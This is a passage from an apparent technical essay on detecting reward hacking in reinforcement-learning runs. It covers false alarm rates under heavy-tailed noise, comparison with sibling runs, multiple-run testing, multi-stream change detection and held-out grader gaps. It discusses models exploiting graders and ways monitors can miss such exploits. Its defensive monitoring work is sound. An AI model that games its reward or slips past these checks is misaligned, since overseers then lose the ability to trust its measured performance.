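The step from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations depends heavily on scores following a bell curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that scores in reinforcement learning can be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. Scores can also fall into several clusters, and Chan and colleagues find that they often cluster near the starting and final levels.

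A standard model for noise with frequent outliers is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Under this model, the jump alarm goes off by chance in 2 percent of checks at a threshold of 3.1 spreads and in 0.6 percent at 4.8. The stricter threshold therefore makes false alarms only about three times rarer, compared with about a thousand times rarer if the noise followed a bell curve. A false alarm rate of one in a million would require a threshold of about 91 spreads. Averaging over many rollouts brings the noise closer to a bell curve, but the far tail, which determines the rate of very rare false alarms, is the last part to get close.

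A developer can measure an alarm's false alarm rate on clean runs, but confirming a very low rate takes many runs. If 100 clean runs with 100 checks each produce no false alarm, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.03 percent per check. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take 30,000 such runs. A safeguard that takes less compute is to require two high values in a row before the alarm goes off. If the outliers are independent, this reduces the 2 percent rate to 0.04 percent, and a lasting exploit triggers the alarm only slightly later.

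Robust statistics can also hide an exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends summarising scores across runs and tasks with the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but if one run in 50 finds an exploit and gets the highest score, the interquartile mean leaves that score out. Robust measures are useful for setting the baseline, and the software should then compare each run with it.

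Rewards also drift upwards as a system learns. If ordinary learning adds 0.05 points per step in the boat race, the average passes the 4-point threshold after about 80 steps without any exploit. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would raise a false alarm even sooner.

Chan and colleagues remove such trends by subtracting each value from the next. This would work poorly for the 20-point exploit, because the exploit raises the average by at most 0.5 points per step, while the difference between neighbouring values has a random error of 1.8 points. Comparing values 20 steps apart works much better, because the exploit then adds as much as 9.2 points, or five times the random error, while ordinary learning adds only 1 point. The best interval depends on how fast the exploit spreads, which the developer doesn't know in advance, so it makes sense to try several.

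Real progress can easily set off an alarm. *Reward hacking proxy*, a page from the manual of the training monitor rlwatch, describes two checks, one of which compares the variance of the reward with a baseline measured over the first 20 steps after a warm-up period. This check gives a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. If a model improves from passing 5 percent of its tasks to passing 20 percent without using an exploit, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward rises from 0.0475 to 0.16, which is enough for a warning. The manual advises users to raise the limit for rewards of this kind.

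The other check tests at every step whether the rewards form two clusters, using a significance level of 5 percent. If each test had exactly a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a hundred independent tests would give at least one 99.4 percent of the time. The real figure may be much lower, because successive tests can share data and the test gives false alarms less than 5 percent of the time when rewards follow a bell curve. But pass-or-fail rewards always form two clusters, whether or not the model has found an exploit.

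Runs that share code or data are not independent. If they all receive the same problems in the same order, an easy batch raises every curve at once. In the extreme case, a hundred runs with identical noise have the same 9.5 percent chance of a false alarm as one run, but each false alarm occurs in all hundred, so the expected number of false alarms is still ten. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, so it doesn't automatically apply here. The method of Dandapanthula and Ramdas allows for dependence if each run's detector remains valid for someone who can also see the other runs.

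### How many alarms are real

Saying that an alarm "fails" with a hundred runs can mean that a false alarm is almost certain, that most alarms are false, or that there are too many alarms to review. The number of runs affects each of these problems differently.

In the next table, 2 percent of runs contain an exploit, the alarm catches 80 percent of those, and 9.5 percent of clean runs produce a false alarm.

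| Runs | Chance of any false alarm | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Real share of expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.93 | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 9.3 | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 16 | 93 | 15% |

As more runs are watched, at least one false alarm soon becomes almost certain, but each alarm is still just as likely to be real. Real and false alarms both increase in proportion to the number of runs, so 15 percent of alarms are real however many runs are watched, as long as the threshold and the rates stay the same. The number of alarms to review grows from about 1 to 109 for the largest group, which would take about 36 hours at 20 minutes each.

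The share of alarms that are real is low because exploits are rare in this example. If half of all runs contained an exploit, the same alarm would be right 89 percent of the times it went off. A developer therefore can't judge an alarm by its false-alarm rate alone. The base rate (the share of runs with an exploit) also matters, and it is usually unknown until somebody reviews a random sample of runs.

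With normal noise, a threshold of 4.8 standard deviations would remove nearly all the false alarms in the table. If the alarm still caught 80 percent of exploits, over 99 percent of alarms would be real. But this calculation leaves out honest discoveries, which can cause jumps just as large. If 5 percent of the clean runs make one, a hundred runs produce about five such alarms in addition to the 1.6 real ones, and only 25 percent of alarms are real. Raising the threshold further would not help, because these jumps are not noise, so the developer has to look at rollouts or use another signal.

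### Using the other runs as a comparison

Sibling runs, which have the same settings but different seeds, show how the reward normally behaves at each stage of training. Subtracting the siblings' median reward from a run's reward at the same step removes their shared steady improvement and the effect of easy and hard batches. This eliminates much of the drift that makes a single run hard to judge.

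*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses repeated runs in this way and compares them to measuring the same object twice to check a ruler's precision. The researchers had been treating any difference in results between two training recipes as an effect of the recipe. When they repeated one recipe with new seeds, they found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the error from the limited number of test questions. Verma likewise warns that step-to-step variation in one curve cannot replace a measurement across independent runs.

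An exploit stands out more clearly when sibling runs have similar scores. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds, so a run that is 5 points ahead is not unusual. He calculates that confirming a 5-point difference between two recipes takes 16 seeds per recipe, and confirming a 2-point difference takes about 99. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding models with 32 billion parameters varied by at most half a percentage point across three seeds. A run 5 points ahead of those siblings would be about ten standard deviations above them.

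Three seeds give only a rough idea of the usual variation, however, and *CRAX* cautions that using few seeds can make the variation look smaller than it is. In its simulated control tasks, the uncertainty in the average score was about 90 percent of the score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. The same problem affects a comparison between one run and its siblings, so having more siblings makes the alarm more sensitive. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent with normally distributed variation, the run has to be 11.4 estimated standard deviations above the average of four siblings, 4.7 above that of nine or 3.3 above that of 49.

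The comparison works best before the exploit becomes common among the sibling runs. Deng and colleagues found that onset varies widely between repeated runs, so the first run to exploit a flaw will often have siblings that haven't found it yet. But one run can also make an honest discovery before the others, so being ahead of its siblings doesn't show whether a run has found an exploit or a legitimate improvement.

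### Repeating a jump

When a run triggers the alarm, the developer can load the saved model and generate a new batch of rollouts to see whether the jump recurs. If noise passes the threshold once in 1,000 checks, it passes in two independent batches in a row once in a million. The ten false alarms expected from a hundred runs would fall to about 0.01, and each alarm would require only one extra batch. Using different problems in the new batch also shows whether the jump came from an unusually easy selection.

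A second successful batch rules out sampling noise, but it doesn't distinguish an exploit from a legitimate new skill. Another check, which takes more compute, is to train new runs from a copy saved before the jump. If several of them make the same jump, the behaviour is easy to discover from that point. If none does, the first jump could still have been real, but the discovery may have depended on luck.

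### When several runs jump together

If a hundred independent runs each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, five of them will raise a false alarm at the same step less than once in 10 million steps. A cluster of alarms therefore suggests a common cause. Runs that discover an old flaw independently would usually do so at different times, as they did in Deng's experiments, so simultaneous alarms point to a recent change, such as an update that makes the grader accept every answer.

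When several runs jump, the timing can help identify the cause. If runs that started on different days jump in the same hour, that suggests a fault in a service they share. If they jump at the same training step but on different days, the cause is more likely the order of the problems or a scheduled change in settings. Runs that copy one another's networks, as in population-based training, can also jump together after one finds an exploit.

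Comparing siblings with each other won't reveal a flaw that affects all of them equally, because no run stands out. Software can look for shared changes by combining the evidence from all the runs. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, compared several ways of doing this on 100 simulated data streams with normal noise. In the affected streams, the average rose by one standard deviation. They set each alarm to go off by chance about once in 5,000 time steps and measured how long it took to detect the change:

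| Streams affected | Watch the most extreme stream | Add the evidence from all streams | Mixture method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 25.5 steps | 52.3 steps | 31.6 steps |
| 3 of 100 | 18.1 steps | 18.7 steps | 14.2 steps |
| 10 of 100 | 12.6 steps | 6.7 steps | 6.7 steps |
| 100 of 100 | 7.2 steps | 2.0 steps | 2.0 steps |

Watching only the most extreme stream works best when a single stream has changed, because including the others just adds noise. When many have changed, watching only one ignores most of the evidence. The mixture method gives little weight to streams with weak evidence. In this test it was set up for a tenth of the streams being affected, and it did reasonably well even when the true fraction was different. For a developer, the first column corresponds to an exploit in a single run and the second to a bug shared by many runs. Running both alarms with slightly stricter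 thresholds would cover both cases.

A combined alarm can go off before it is clear which runs have changed because, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas note, identifying the affected streams can take more evidence than detecting a change. The simulated changes were also abrupt, whereas an exploit spreads over many steps. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapts the mixture method to detect when the averages of some streams start to rise or fall gradually, which is closer to the early part of an S-curve.

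### Ceilings, records and gaps

The number of runs affects the other warning signs very differently. The table assumes all runs are honest. The record is the best score from ten earlier runs of the same kind. The last column extends the earlier calculation for a 5-point gap between two graders marking the same answers.

| Runs | Chance of passing a proved ceiling | Chance of beating the old record | Test items needed per run for a 5-point gap |
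|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% | 275 |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 465 |
| 100 | 0% | 91% | 655 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99% | 840 |

If a proof shows that no run can score above a certain value without an exploit, an alarm set at that value needs no correction for the number of runs watched, apart from an allowance for measurement error. The proof may rest on a false assumption, but reviewing a few of the runs that pass the limit should reveal the mistake, and fixing it once fixes the alarm for every run.

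A past record becomes less useful as an alarm threshold with every additional run. The best of *K* new runs beats the best of ten equally good earlier ones with probability *K*/(*K* + 10), whatever the shape of the noise. With a hundred new runs, that probability is about 91%, so a new record alone is no reason for suspicion. The margin over the old record is more informative. If honest scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten runs scores about 108 on average and the best of a thousand about 116, so a score of 200 would still be remarkable.

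A gap between the reward and a held-out measure lies between these two cases. Each run gives another chance for a noisy test to show a gap that isn't there. The figures in the last column keep the chance of any false alarm across all the runs at 5 percent, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 5-point gap in a given run. With a hundred runs, each run needs about 2.4 times as many test items as a single run would. One round of checks on all hundred then takes about 65,000 gradings by the held-out judge.

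If the held-out judge is stricter than the training grader, every run will show a gap, and a run with an exploit should show a larger gap than the others. A developer can save money by checking only the runs whose reward has jumped, but this would miss exploits that replace correct answers without raising the reward.
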